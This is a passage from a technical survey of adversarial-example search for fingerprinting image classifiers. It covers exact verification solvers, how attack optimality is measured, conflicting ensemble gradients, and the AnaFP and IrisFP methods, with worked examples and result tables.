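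Branch and bound then searches the patterns. It first lets every $b$ take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is a linear program whose minimum cannot exceed the true minimum, so it gives a lower bound. The solver then picks a unit, solves one version of the problem with the unit on and another with it off, and repeats this within each version. The size of the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far is an upper bound, and the solver discards any branch whose lower bound exceeds it. When the lower and upper bounds meet, the solver has proved that this perturbation is minimal. If time runs out first, the true minimum lies between the two bounds.

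Solvers based on satisfiability determine whether any perturbation of at most a given size makes the model output $t$. Bisection over the size then gives the minimum to any chosen precision. Reluplex, an early solver of this kind, extends the simplex method for linear programming to ReLU units. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, adds clause learning, which means it records any combination of on and off units that leads to a contradiction and never tries that combination again.

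Given enough time, all these methods return either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. In principle, they could also handle the conditions on surrogates and references. The program would contain a copy of the constraints for every model, all sharing the same $\delta$, and a 0-or-1 variable for each model that is allowed to fail. For the CIFAR-10 search of Lukas and colleagues, the program would have to include 37 networks at once.

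### How large a network can be

The solver's difficulty depends more on how many units can switch between on and off within the budget than on the total number of units. Suppose a unit's input is $0.5+2\delta_1-\delta_2$. With a budget of 0.1, the input stays between 0.2 and 0.8, so the unit is always on and needs no 0-or-1 variable. With a budget of 0.2, the input ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, and the solver may have to consider both states. Tjeng and colleagues compute these ranges first with interval arithmetic, then with slower linear programs for the units that could still be on or off.

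The table shows four of their networks, all trained to resist perturbations. The times are for deciding whether any wrong answer is possible within the budget, with a limit of 20 minutes per image.

| Network and training | Images and budget | ReLU units | Undecided units | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | Digits, 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | Digits, 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
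| One hidden layer, certified training | Digits, 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 312 s |
| Residual, certified training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s |

The smallest network took longest, and the solver ran out of time on 16% of its images. The largest took 15 seconds on average, and only 0.31% of its images hit the limit. But making the largest network easy to analyse greatly reduced its accuracy, and it misclassifies 73% of ordinary test images. Croce and Hein say that exact solutions take too much computation to be practical for large networks with normal training.

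Solvers have improved since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds for many branches at once on a graphics processor and uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks. NeuralSAT came second. Each problem had a time limit, and a set of 100 problems could allow an average of 3.6 minutes per problem. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

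The problem sets included networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, as well as VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier whose standard version has about 13.6 million ReLU units, over 100 times as many as the residual network above. The tools only had to decide particular questions, and a question can be easy if the allowed perturbation leaves nearly all units fixed, so the results do not show that the tools can find minimal perturbations for VGG-16. One tool, NNV, has a mode for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

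Faster methods skip the branching and compute a lower bound from a relaxed problem. On small networks for handwritten digits, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best such bound was less than half the true minimum in the infinity norm. If an attack finds a perturbation of 8 grey levels and such a bound proves that at least 3 are necessary, the attack may have found the smallest possible perturbation or one much larger than necessary.

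### Measured gaps on small networks

Exact solvers can show whether an attack missed a smaller perturbation. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) aimed each of ten handwritten digit images at all nine wrong classes. They ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on a network with fewer than 100 hidden units, then used Reluplex to search for smaller perturbations. In the infinity norm, Reluplex finished on 38 of the 90 cases. The attack's perturbations in those cases averaged 0.042, against a true minimum of 0.038, and the average improvement per case was 11.6%. On a version of the network with adversarial training, Reluplex finished 81 cases, and the average improvement was again 11.6%.

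Those averages include many cases where the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. For one image of a 9, the gap on the adversarially trained network ranged from 21% to 47% across the target classes. For most of those targets, the gradient had at first led away from the best solution, as in the two-unit example. The 38 finished cases on the ordinary network had smaller perturbations than the unfinished ones, so the gap could be different for those harder cases.

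Tjeng and colleagues measured how often projected gradient descent fails to find an adversarial example when one exists. They tested four networks of the same design, each trained to resist perturbations up to a different size. Their error rates include images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. The last column below excludes those images and gives the share of the remaining vulnerable images that the attack missed.

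| Budget | Error, no attack | Error, gradient attack | Error, exact solver | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The attack mostly missed images whose smallest adversarial perturbation was close to the budget. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many such images as possible, so that it only seems robust.

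Neither gap is very serious for an owner who wants to recognise copies. A perturbation that is 12% larger than necessary still fits if the budget has room, and an owner who finds nothing for one photograph can try another. But these gaps come from small networks and from searches with one condition to meet, so they are weak evidence of how far CEM's results are from the best possible conferrability.

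### The best of a pool

For large networks, the usual substitute for the true minimum is the smallest perturbation that any of a large pool of attacks has found. Cinà and colleagues turn this into a score that they call optimality. Let $\rho(\varepsilon)$ be the share of images that a model still classifies correctly when an attack has a budget of $\varepsilon$. Plotted against $\varepsilon$, this share falls from the ordinary accuracy $\rho(0)$, and a stronger attack leaves a smaller area under the curve. If $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which the pool fools the model on every image, then

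$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{pool}}}$$

where each $A$ is the area under a curve from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$. Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest perturbations in the pool are 1, 2, 3 and 4 grey levels. An attack that finds 1, 2, 4 and 4 has an area of 2.75, compared with 2.5 for the pool. Its optimality is $(4-2.75)/(4-2.5)$, or 83%.

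Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks. In the infinity norm on CIFAR-10, the two leading versions of APGD scored about 97.5%, while the single sign step scored 62.9%. The choice of attack therefore matters a lot, but the leading attacks come close to the best results from the whole pool.

Scionis and colleagues use the same score to combine attacks. Starting with none, they repeatedly add the block of queries that raises the average optimality most per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass. They stop at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They chose the combinations on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. In the infinity norm, the largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13, and its average optimality was slightly higher (99.6% versus 99.2%).

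AutoAttack, which was designed to attack at a single budget, still did better by an average of 0.2 percentage points at the budget its users normally report. The largest combination matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 models. AutoAttack also averaged no more than 6,691 queries per image on any model at that budget, but the combination covers every budget in one run.

An attack that scores 99.6% can still be more than 0.4% above the true minimum, because the score compares it only with the pool's best result, and the whole pool can miss the minimum. In the two-unit example, every attack that starts at zero and follows the gradient finds 0.5, although the minimum is 0.4. In a pool of such attacks, each would score 100%. This could realistically happen because the attacks in a pool have a lot in common. Scionis and colleagues use only attacks that follow gradients, and warn that their results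 are unreliable for defences that obscure gradients. Adding attacks or queries can lower the pool's best distance and never raises it, so a larger pool is better, but the score does not show when the pool is large enough.

### Causes of failure and their remedies

The search stops at once if the gradient of the loss rounds to zero, and the usual remedy is a loss based on the margin. In a comparison by Cinà and colleagues on ImageNet in the infinity norm, the original code for APGD scored 39.1% and a version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy, while AdvLib's default is the margin divided by the spread of the largest logits. This difference probably explains much of the gap, though the code may also differ in other ways. Scionis and colleagues include both losses in their combinations, since each can succeed where the other fails.

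Large fixed steps can jump over a solution. Suppose the peak at 0.3 in the three-unit network rose just above zero, so that only perturbations very close to 0.3 worked. A search with steps of 0.2 would alternate forever between 0.2 and 0.4, while one with shrinking steps would settle on the peak. Among the attacks that Cinà and colleagues tested, none that ranked first used a fixed step size. Nearly all the high-ranking ones also normalised the gradient, so its size did not affect the step length. Only a few of them used Adam or momentum, which is a reason to try other optimisers in CEM.

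Each local minimum has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the search ends there. In the original three-unit network, with its peak below zero, a search succeeds only if it starts to the left of −0.2. With a budget of 0.5, a random start succeeds 30% of the time. The success rate is 26% with a budget of 0.41, just above the smallest adversarial perturbation, and 38% with a budget of 0.8. This fits Tjeng and colleagues' finding that attacks fail more often when the smallest adversarial perturbation is close to the budget.

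Ten random restarts would raise the chance of success in this example from 30% to 97%, but restarts can help much less with images, which have many more dimensions. If a search had to start on the right side in ten pixels at once, each with a 30% chance, only about six starts in a million would work. Real basins have more complicated shapes, but this example may help explain a result of Carlini and colleagues. Random steps before the attack made little difference to their gaps, whereas a small step towards the known best solution, a direction an attacker does not know in advance, was enough for gradient descent to reach it.

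Restarts can use the results of earlier runs. Croce and Hein start each new run of FAB at a random point half as far from the original image as the best adversarial example found so far. FMN can start from an image of the target class, so that it approaches the boundary from the other side and can end in a different basin.

With a fixed total number of steps, more restarts leave fewer steps for each run. The Art library's version of APGD scored 77.5% on CIFAR-10 in the infinity norm, compared with 97.5% for the original. Cinà and colleagues attributed the library's poor results to its default of five random starts instead of one, which used up the queries before the attack had tried smaller budgets. Restarts are more useful when queries are plentiful. The 12,000-query combination of Scionis and colleagues uses 8,700 queries for restarts, but going from 4,000 to 12,000 queries raised the average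 optimality on the 13 test models only from 99.3% to 99.6%.

Restarts take far more computation when the search involves many models. CEM passes the image through 36 models and the source at each step, so 300 steps take about 22,000 forward and backward passes. Ten restarts would take about 220,000 passes for one photograph.

### When the models' gradients conflict

A search on many models can also get stuck because a step that helps with one model may hurt with another. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make every model in ensembles of 1 to 30 ImageNet classifiers give the target class. They measured the size of the averaged gradient after ten steps of a sign method with momentum. The gradient shrank as they averaged more models, until it was close to zero and the search stagnated. They suspect that the gradients of normally trained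 networks point in more or less random directions.

Random directions alone would not bring the average gradient to zero. If 30 gradients of length 1 are at right angles to one another, their average has length $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18. To get much closer to zero, some of the gradients have to oppose others. But the average gradient is also zero at any local minimum of the averaged loss, so the stagnation may mean that the search has reached a compromise between the models, though not necessarily a good one.

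References make conflict almost unavoidable, because the search must push them away from the class it pushes the surrogates towards. In the earlier two-pixel example, the source has weights $(2,1)$, the surrogate $(1,2)$ and the reference $(4,0)$, and a model outputs $t$ when its score reaches 1. Raising the first two scores and lowering the third gives a combined gradient of $(2,1)+(1,2)-(4,0)=(-1,3)$, so a sign step lowers the first pixel and raises the second by the same amount. Repeated steps end at $(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$. The source's score there is $-\varepsilon$, so it never outputs $t$, however large the budget $\varepsilon$ is. Raising only the second pixel would increase the source's and surrogate's scores without changing the reference's.

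A loss that goes flat once a model behaves as required, like the one Perdomo and Singer tested, would help here because the reference would have no influence until its score approached 1. CEM's $\alpha$ term does not go flat, so it keeps rewarding a lower average score among the references.

Liu and colleagues recommend two kinds of remedy. The first is variance reduction, which they illustrate with a method called SVRE. Variance reduction comes from the training of machine-learning models, where it corrects steps based on a small sample of the data. In an attack, the sample is a single model. The search computes the average gradient of all $T$ models at a checkpoint $\tilde x$, then takes several cheaper steps, each with one randomly chosen model $k$:

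$$g=\nabla L_k(x')-\nabla L_k(\tilde x)+\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\nabla L_i(\tilde x)$$

Suppose model $k$'s gradient for one pixel is 5 at the checkpoint, while the average over all models is 1. A few steps later, model $k$'s gradient is 5.2. A step based on that model alone would use 5.2, but the corrected value is $5.2-5+1=1.2$. The correction removes the part of the gradient that was peculiar to model $k$ at the checkpoint and keeps the change since then. This makes the steps less erratic, but it cannot remove conflicts between the models' gradients. If those gradients average to zero at the checkpoint, the corrected steps also start from zero.

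The Common Weakness method tries to find places where the models do agree. Let $p_i$ be the local minimum of model $i$'s loss that is closest to the current image $x'$, and let $H_i$ be the matrix of second derivatives there, which describes how sharply the loss curves. The method minimises an approximation to the average loss:

$$\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big[L_i(p_i)+\tfrac12(x'-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x'-p_i)\Big]$$

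The second term is small if the models' minima are close together or if the loss is flat around them. If two models have minima at 0.2 and 0.4 along some direction and the image is at 0.3, the term adds 0.5 to each model's loss when the second derivative is 100, but only 0.02 when it is 4. To bring the minima closer together, the method favours images at which the models' gradients point in similar directions.

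Liu and colleagues found that the averaged gradient did not collapse with the Common Weakness method, even with 30 models. The method also fooled models outside the ensemble more often than the plain momentum method did. The plain method's success rate still rose as the ensemble grew, so adding models helped despite the conflict. The goal in all these experiments was to fool every model, so they do not show whether the Common Weakness method works when some models must not be fooled.

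### Flat and sharp minima

A flat minimum can be better than a deeper one because no other model has exactly the same loss surface as the ensemble. Suppose that, at distance $d$ from an optimum, the target's margin is $2-200d^2$ if the optimum is sharp and $1.5-5d^2$ if it is flat. On the ensemble, the sharp optimum has the higher margin. But if another model's optima are shifted by 0.1, its margin is 0 at the ensemble's sharp optimum and 1.45 at the flat one.

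There are two common ways to measure flatness around an image $x'$, given a radius $\xi$:

$$\Psi_0=\max_{\|v\|\le\xi}\big(L(x'+v)-L(x')\big),\qquad \Psi_1=\xi\max_{\|v\|\le\xi}\|\nabla L(x'+v)\|_2$$

The zeroth-order measure $\Psi_0$ is the largest rise in the loss within a given radius, and the first-order measure $\Psi_1$ is based on the steepest gradient within it. An attack can add either to its loss as a penalty. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* that both can mislead the search. If the radius is too small, $\Psi_0$ can be low at a poor local minimum. A search that uses $\Psi_1$ can settle on a small flat patch surrounded by steep slopes, which they call deceptive flatness. They propose penalizing a weighted sum of the two measures and report that the resulting attack transfers better than six earlier ones, in tests that counted any wrong answer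 as a success.

It is unclear why the sum should help. Within a ball of radius $\xi$ in the 2-norm, the loss cannot rise by more than $\xi$ times the steepest gradient, so $\Psi_0$ is never larger than $\Psi_1$. If $\Psi_1$ is close to zero on a deceptive patch, $\Psi_0$ is too, and so is any weighted average of them. The improvement would then have to come from how the attack approximates the two maxima, which it cannot compute exactly and estimates by sampling nearby points. A larger radius would reach the steep slopes, but the right radius depends on how much the unseen models differ from the ensemble.

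For conferrable examples, flatness can also be a disadvantage. Suppose that a surrogate's optimum is shifted by 0.05 and a reference's by 0.2.

| Optimum | Margin on the ensemble | Margin on the surrogate | Margin on the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, $2-200d^2$ | 2.0 | 1.5 | −6.0 |
| Flat, $1.5-5d^2$ | 1.5 | 1.49 | 1.3 |

Both models output $t$ at the flat minimum, but only the surrogate does at the sharp one. Transfer attacks aim to fool every model, so research on them favours flat minima. An owner who wants to tell copies from independent models needs a minimum flat enough that the perturbation still works on copies despite their differences from the source, but sharp enough that it fails on models that differ more.

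## Finding the nearest boundary first, then choosing how far to cross it

CEM adjusts thousands of pixel values while tracking 36 models besides the source, and the models' gradients often conflict. AnaFP, which Yang and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, first uses the source model alone to find a direction in which to change the image. It then uses other models to choose a single number, the distance to go in that direction.

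The method starts from training images, called anchors, that the source classifies correctly by a wide margin (at least 8 for image classifiers). Independent models probably classify these images correctly too, and with room to spare. For each anchor $x$, AnaFP runs the 2-norm version of the Carlini and Wagner attack to find the smallest perturbation $\delta^*$ that changes the source's answer. It then stretches this perturbation by a factor $\tau>1$:

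$$x'=x+\tau\,\delta^*$$

At $\tau=1$ the image is on the decision boundary, and at $\tau=1.3$ it has moved 30% farther. The expected answer $t$ is the class the source model assigns to $x'$, so the owner does not choose it beforehand.

Choosing $\tau$ involves the trade-off described earlier between surviving changes to the source model and leaving reference models unaffected. In AnaFP, the first requirement sets a lower bound on $\tau$ and the second sets an upper bound.

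### The lower bound, from modified copies

Suppose modifying the source changes each of its logits at $x'$ by at most $\epsilon_{\text{logit}}$. In the worst case, the logit of $t$ falls by this amount and the logit of the original class rises by it, which shrinks the lead of $t$ over the original class by $2\epsilon_{\text{logit}}$. The lead at $x'$ in the unmodified source must therefore be larger than $2\epsilon_{\text{logit}}$.

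The lead is zero at the boundary. Let $c$ be the 2-norm of its gradient there. Since $\delta^*$ is the shortest way to the boundary, it points along this gradient, and the lead grows by about $c$ per unit of distance. The stretched image lies $(\tau-1)\|\delta^*\|_2$ past the boundary, so its lead is about $c(\tau-1)\|\delta^*\|_2$. Requiring this to exceed $2\epsilon_{\text{logit}}$ gives

$$\tau>1+\frac{2\,\epsilon_{\text{logit}}}{c\,\|\delta^*\|_2}$$

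The bound is approximate because it assumes that the gradient stays the same past the boundary, but the owner has the source model and can measure the lead at $x'$ directly. A more serious problem is that the derivation compares $t$ only with the original class. If the source model classifies a perturbed dog photograph as an aeroplane with a lead of 2 over dog but only 0.1 over cat, a slightly modified copy of the model could classify it as a cat.

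### The upper bound, from references

The second bound needs a limit on how quickly a reference's logits can change. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, review the standard tool for this, the Lipschitz constant. A model with logits $z$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for any two inputs $u$ and $v$,

$$\|z(u)-z(v)\|_2\le L\,\|u-v\|_2$$

AnaFP needs this only near the anchor. Let $m$ be the smallest margin by which any reference classifies the anchor correctly, and let $L$ be large enough for every reference. Going from $x$ to $x'$ covers a distance of $\tau\|\delta^*\|_2$, so no logit can change by more than $L\tau\|\delta^*\|_2$. If the original class loses that much and another class gains it, the margin falls by twice that amount. It stays positive if

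$$\tau<\frac{m}{2L\,\|\delta^*\|_2}$$

This condition is stricter than necessary because it requires every reference to keep the original class, while the problem only requires that no reference output $t$.

The factor of 2 is also larger than necessary. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that $\sqrt2$ is enough. If one logit falls by $a$ and another rises by $a$, the logit vector moves by at least $\sqrt{a^2+a^2}=\sqrt2\,a$. The vector can move by at most $L\tau\|\delta^*\|_2$, so two logits cannot both change by that much, although the derivation of AnaFP's bound allows it.

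### A worked example

Take a perturbation of norm 0.5, a gradient norm of 4 and a logit shift of 0.3. The lower bound is

$$1+\frac{2\times0.3}{4\times0.5}=1.3$$

If the references have a margin of 6 at the anchor and a Lipschitz constant of 3, the upper bound is

$$\frac{6}{2\times3\times0.5}=2$$

Any $\tau$ between 1.3 and 2 meets both conditions. If the Lipschitz constant is 5, the upper bound falls to 1.2 and no $\tau$ meets both. But with Tsuzuku and colleagues' factor of $\sqrt2$, the upper bound would be 1.70, and values between 1.3 and 1.7 would still work. Some of the anchors that AnaFP discards may therefore be usable.

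Multiplying both bounds by $\|\delta^*\|_2$ turns them into distances from the anchor. A suitable $\tau$ exists when

$$\|\delta^*\|_2+\frac{2\,\epsilon_{\text{logit}}}{c}<\frac{m}{2L}$$

The left side is the distance to the source's boundary plus a safety distance for modified copies. The right side is the distance at which a reference's output might first change. In the example, the left side is 0.65 and the right side is 1.0, which falls to 0.6 with the larger Lipschitz constant. So the best anchors are images that the references classify securely but that lie close to the source's boundary.

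The logit shift depends on where $x'$ is, so the lower bound changes with $\tau$. AnaFP therefore tries 500 evenly spaced values of $\tau$ between 1 and the upper bound. It measures the shift at each value, drops the values that violate the lower bound, and picks the remaining value whose distance to its nearer bound is largest. If the shift were 0.3 throughout, it would pick about 1.65. If no value passes, AnaFP discards the anchor.

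AnaFP searches only one line, so it may discard an anchor even when a perturbation off that line would work. In the earlier two-pixel example, the source's nearest boundary point in the 2-norm is $(0.4,0.2)$. The reference with weights $(4,0)$ scores 1.6 there and already outputs $t$, and stretching the perturbation raises its score further. AnaFP would find nothing, although $(0.24,0.52)$ meets the conditions on the source, the surrogate and that reference.

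### Finite pools and quantiles

The bounds hold for every copy and every reference only if $\epsilon_{\text{logit}}$, $m$ and $L$ are true worst cases over all such models. Yang and colleagues estimate them from six fine-tuned and distilled copies and six references trained from scratch with two architectures. A new reference can have a smaller margin or a steeper slope than all six, in which case the bounds may not hold for it.

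AnaFP relaxes the bounds further by replacing the smallest margin in the pool with a chosen quantile of the margins, and the largest Lipschitz constant with a quantile of the constants. For CIFAR-10, both quantiles are medians. Half the reference models in the pool then have margins no larger than the assumed one, so the inequality can fail for models the owner has already trained. AnaFP keeps the logit shift at its maximum over the pool because changing its quantile made little difference.

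The worst-case bound is strict partly because it combines one model's margin with another's Lipschitz constant. Suppose one reference model has a margin of 6 and a Lipschitz constant of 3, and a second has the same logits multiplied by two, so its margin is 12 and its constant is 6. In the worked example, each model alone gives an upper bound of 2. Combining the smaller margin with the larger constant gives an upper bound of 1, which rules out every $\tau$. Taking a quantile of the ratio $m/L$ across models would avoid this.

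The Lipschitz constants are also estimates. For each reference, AnaFP divides the change in the logits between the anchor and the boundary point by the distance between them. This doesn't account for a steeper slope beyond the boundary point, where $x'$ lies. Suppose a reference's logits change by 1 over the distance of 0.5 from the anchor to the boundary point, then by 4 over the next 0.5. The estimate is 2, but the average slope over the whole distance could be as high as 5. With a margin of 6, the upper bound would be 3 instead of 1.2.

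Sampling gradients at more points would help but would not restore the guarantee. The CLEVER method, for example, estimates a local Lipschitz constant from gradients at many random points. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) criticises it for overestimating the perturbation size needed to fool a network whose gradients are misleadingly small.

Provable Lipschitz bounds can be very loose. For a network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a bound about 40 times as large as the steepest slope they could find. The same factor would raise $L$ from 3 to 120 in the worked example and lower the upper bound on $\tau$ to 0.05, far too small to reach the boundary. For networks like the one they tested, AnaFP would have to rely on estimates, which give no guarantee, because a provable bound would exclude every input. The formulas are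 still a reasonable way to choose $\tau$, but only tests on other models can show that the inputs work.

### How well the inputs separate copies from references

Yang and colleagues test each fingerprint on 120 copies and 120 independent models that were not used to make it. They record each model's matching rate and summarise the results with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve plots the share of copies that a test catches against the share of independent models that it wrongly flags, as the threshold on the matching rate varies. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen copy has a higher matching rate than a randomly chosen independent model, with ties counting as half.

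If two copies have matching rates of 0.9 and 0.6, and two independent models have rates of 0.7 and 0.2, the copy has the higher rate in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the rates, so it can be high even if copies fail to match on many inputs or independent models match on many.

The choice of quantiles has a large effect on CIFAR-10:

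| Quantile for margin / Lipschitz constant | Usable inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0 | – |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0 | – |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 11 | 0.848 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 33 | 0.906 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 56 | 0.957 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 103 | 0.959 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 228 | 0.951 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 428 | 0.938 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 1,158 | 0.896 |

The strictest settings leave no inputs to test with. The 11 inputs that survive at 0.3/0.7 may well be better individually than the 1,158 at the loosest setting, but a matching rate based on 11 answers is noisy. At the loosest setting, the larger number of inputs does not make up for their lower quality. Comparing fingerprints of equal size would separate the effects of number and quality.

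With its chosen settings, AnaFP had the highest AUC on each image dataset among seven fingerprinting methods, which did not include CEM. It scored 0.957 on CIFAR-10, 0.893 on CIFAR-100 and 0.963 on handwritten digits. The next-best method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was ADV-TRA, which builds chains of inputs that cross several boundaries and scored 0.878 and 0.850. On digits, it was UAP, which adds one shared perturbation to many images and scored 0.906.

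These averages hide a large difference between kinds of copies:

| Modification | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 1.000 | 0.963 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.979 | 0.954 |
| Adversarial training | 0.983 | 0.930 |
| Distillation | 0.756 | 0.596 |
| Pruning, then distillation | 0.689 | 0.574 |

The first three start from the source's weights, so their logits plausibly shift only a little. A distilled copy is trained using only the source's outputs and can differ greatly at $x'$. At one threshold on CIFAR-10, the test detected 80% of distilled copies but also flagged 22% of independent models. Lukas and colleagues base their definition of a surrogate on distillation, so AnaFP is weakest on the copies that matter most to the problem as they state it. The other methods also did poorly on distilled copies, and on CIFAR-100 none of them scored more than slightly above 0.60.

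Anchors needed large margins to produce many usable inputs. On CIFAR-10, anchors with a source margin above 5 produced 57, those between 2.5 and 5 produced three, and those below 2.5 produced none. The size of the pools mattered less. Yang and colleagues tried 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 models in each pool, and the AUC levelled off at about six. The AUC was still 0.912 when one pool contained only fine-tuned copies and the other contained references of the source's own architecture.

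### IrisFP and the meeting point of several boundaries

IrisFP, which Geng and the same three colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, proposes a different way around the conflict. An input just across one boundary might have probabilities of 0.52 for $t$, 0.48 for the original class and almost nothing for the rest, so $t$ leads by only 0.04. If the probability not assigned to $t$ is instead spread evenly over all the other classes, $t$ can have a clear lead without a high probability.

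IrisFP searches for inputs near the point where all the class boundaries meet. With $C$ classes, the source model should assign a probability of $1/C+b$ to a randomly chosen target class and split the remainder equally among the other classes. For CIFAR-10, $b$ is 0.2, so the target gets 0.30 and the other nine classes get 0.078 each, a gap of 0.22. The search minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the source's probabilities differ from this pattern, plus a penalty on the 1-norm of the perturbation.

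Each resulting input is a seed for a group of five. IrisFP perturbs it slightly in several ways, each with its own randomly chosen target class, so that the source model assigns varied classes to nearly identical images. An independent model will often assign all five the same class. If the five expected classes are all different, such a model matches at most one of them.

So far IrisFP has used only the source. It now brings in nine copies and nine independent models, ranks the groups by Cohen's $d$, as described earlier, and keeps the best 40. Each group gets its own threshold. Let $\mu_V$ and $\sigma_V$ be the mean and standard deviation of the copies' matching rates on the group, and $\mu_I$ and $\sigma_I$ those of the independent models:

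$$\theta=\frac{\mu_V/\sigma_V+\mu_I/\sigma_I}{1/\sigma_V+1/\sigma_I}$$

With means of 0.9 and 0.3 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.75, which is 1.5 standard deviations from each mean. So a suspect has to match at least four of the five inputs to pass. Its final score is the share of the 40 groups that it passes.

Geng and colleagues compared IrisFP with four other methods, again on 120 copies and 120 independent models:

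| Dataset | IrisFP, ResNet-18 source | Best rival | IrisFP, MobileNet-V2 source | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.799 | 0.936 | 0.860 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.916 | 0.806 | 0.937 | 0.867 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.940 | 0.845 | 0.963 | 0.816 |
| MNIST | 0.854 | 0.820 | 0.876 | 0.805 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.874 | 0.823 | 0.934 | 0.877 |

IrisFP also led with a larger vision transformer as the source, at 0.887 against 0.832. But on distilled copies of the MobileNet-V2 source on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.712, while AKH, the method that starts from naturally misclassified images, reached 0.885. On distilled copies of the transformer, IrisFP scored 0.656.

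These results do not show whether AnaFP or IrisFP is better. AnaFP's 0.957 on CIFAR-10 is higher than IrisFP's 0.893 for a source model with the same architecture, but ADV-TRA scored 0.878 in the AnaFP comparison and 0.799 in the IrisFP comparison, so the IrisFP test models were probably harder. Neither method was compared with the other or with CEM.

Most of IrisFP's advantage seems to come from the stages after the search. On CIFAR-10, the seeds alone had an AUC of 0.691, below three of the four rivals, so a position near the meeting point is not enough by itself on that dataset. Selecting the best seeds with the two model sets raised the AUC to 0.748. Selected groups of five with one common threshold reached 0.812, and individual thresholds brought the full method to 0.893. In Geng and colleagues' tests with the ResNet-18 source on CIFAR-100, enlarging each model set from one to twelve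 models also raised the AUC, from 0.792 to 0.918, and most of the gain came by six.

### What changes under the infinity norm

AnaFP minimises the 2-norm and IrisFP penalises the 1-norm, so neither method solves the infinity-norm problem that Lukas and colleagues pose. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation with a 2-norm of 0.5 can have an infinity norm anywhere from 0.009 to 0.5.

AnaFP's reasoning carries over to the infinity norm with a few substitutions. An owner would start from the smallest perturbation in that norm, which FMN or FAB can look for. Near the boundary, the lead of $t$ then grows by the 1-norm of its gradient $g$ per unit of infinity norm, as in the linear formula. For the references, Luo and colleagues define Lipschitz constants for any pair of norms. If $K$ is the most that any logit can change per unit of infinity norm, the bounds become

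$$1+\frac{2\,\epsilon_{\text{logit}}}{\|g\|_1\,\|\delta^*\|_\infty}<\tau<\frac{m}{2K\,\|\delta^*\|_\infty}$$

The factor of 2 in the upper bound is correct here because two logits can each change by the full amount. The budget also limits the stretch factor to $\tau\le\varepsilon/\|\delta^*\|_\infty$. For the easiest wrong class on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's average perturbation of 0.009 would allow a stretch factor of up to 2.8 under a budget of 0.025. That leaves some room past the source's boundary, but neither AnaFP nor IrisFP has results under such a budget.

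## Whether the conditions hold on models outside the search

The owner trains every model in the optimisation ensemble, so a suspect model is never one of them. The conditions on surrogates and references must therefore hold on models the search has not used. Liu and colleagues compare this to ordinary machine learning, with the models in the ensemble as the training data and the perturbation as what is fitted to them. A perturbation can overfit the ensemble, meeting the conditions on its models but failing them on new ones.

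CEM's perturbations overfit considerably to the models in the search. Their conferrability scores are nearly perfect on those models but only about half as high on unseen ones, so Lukas and colleagues suggest that CEM could benefit from an even larger ensemble.

### How a perturbation can fit an ensemble and nothing else

A perfect score on the ensemble can be weak evidence that a perturbation will work on other models. In an extreme example, each model is linear in a CIFAR-10 image and outputs $t$ when $w\cdot\delta$ reaches 1. Every weight is 0.01 or -0.01, chosen by coin toss, so the models have nothing in common. If we ignore the pixel range, we can build a perturbation for 18 of these models by moving each pixel by 0.25 in the direction that matches the sign of most of its 18 weights, breaking ties at random.

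The chosen direction matches each of the 18 models on about 59% of the pixels. Over 3,072 pixels, this small advantage gives an average score of 1.42 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so all 18 models almost certainly output $t$. The direction matches a 19th model made the same way on only about half the pixels. That model's average score is 0 with the same standard deviation, so it practically never outputs $t$.

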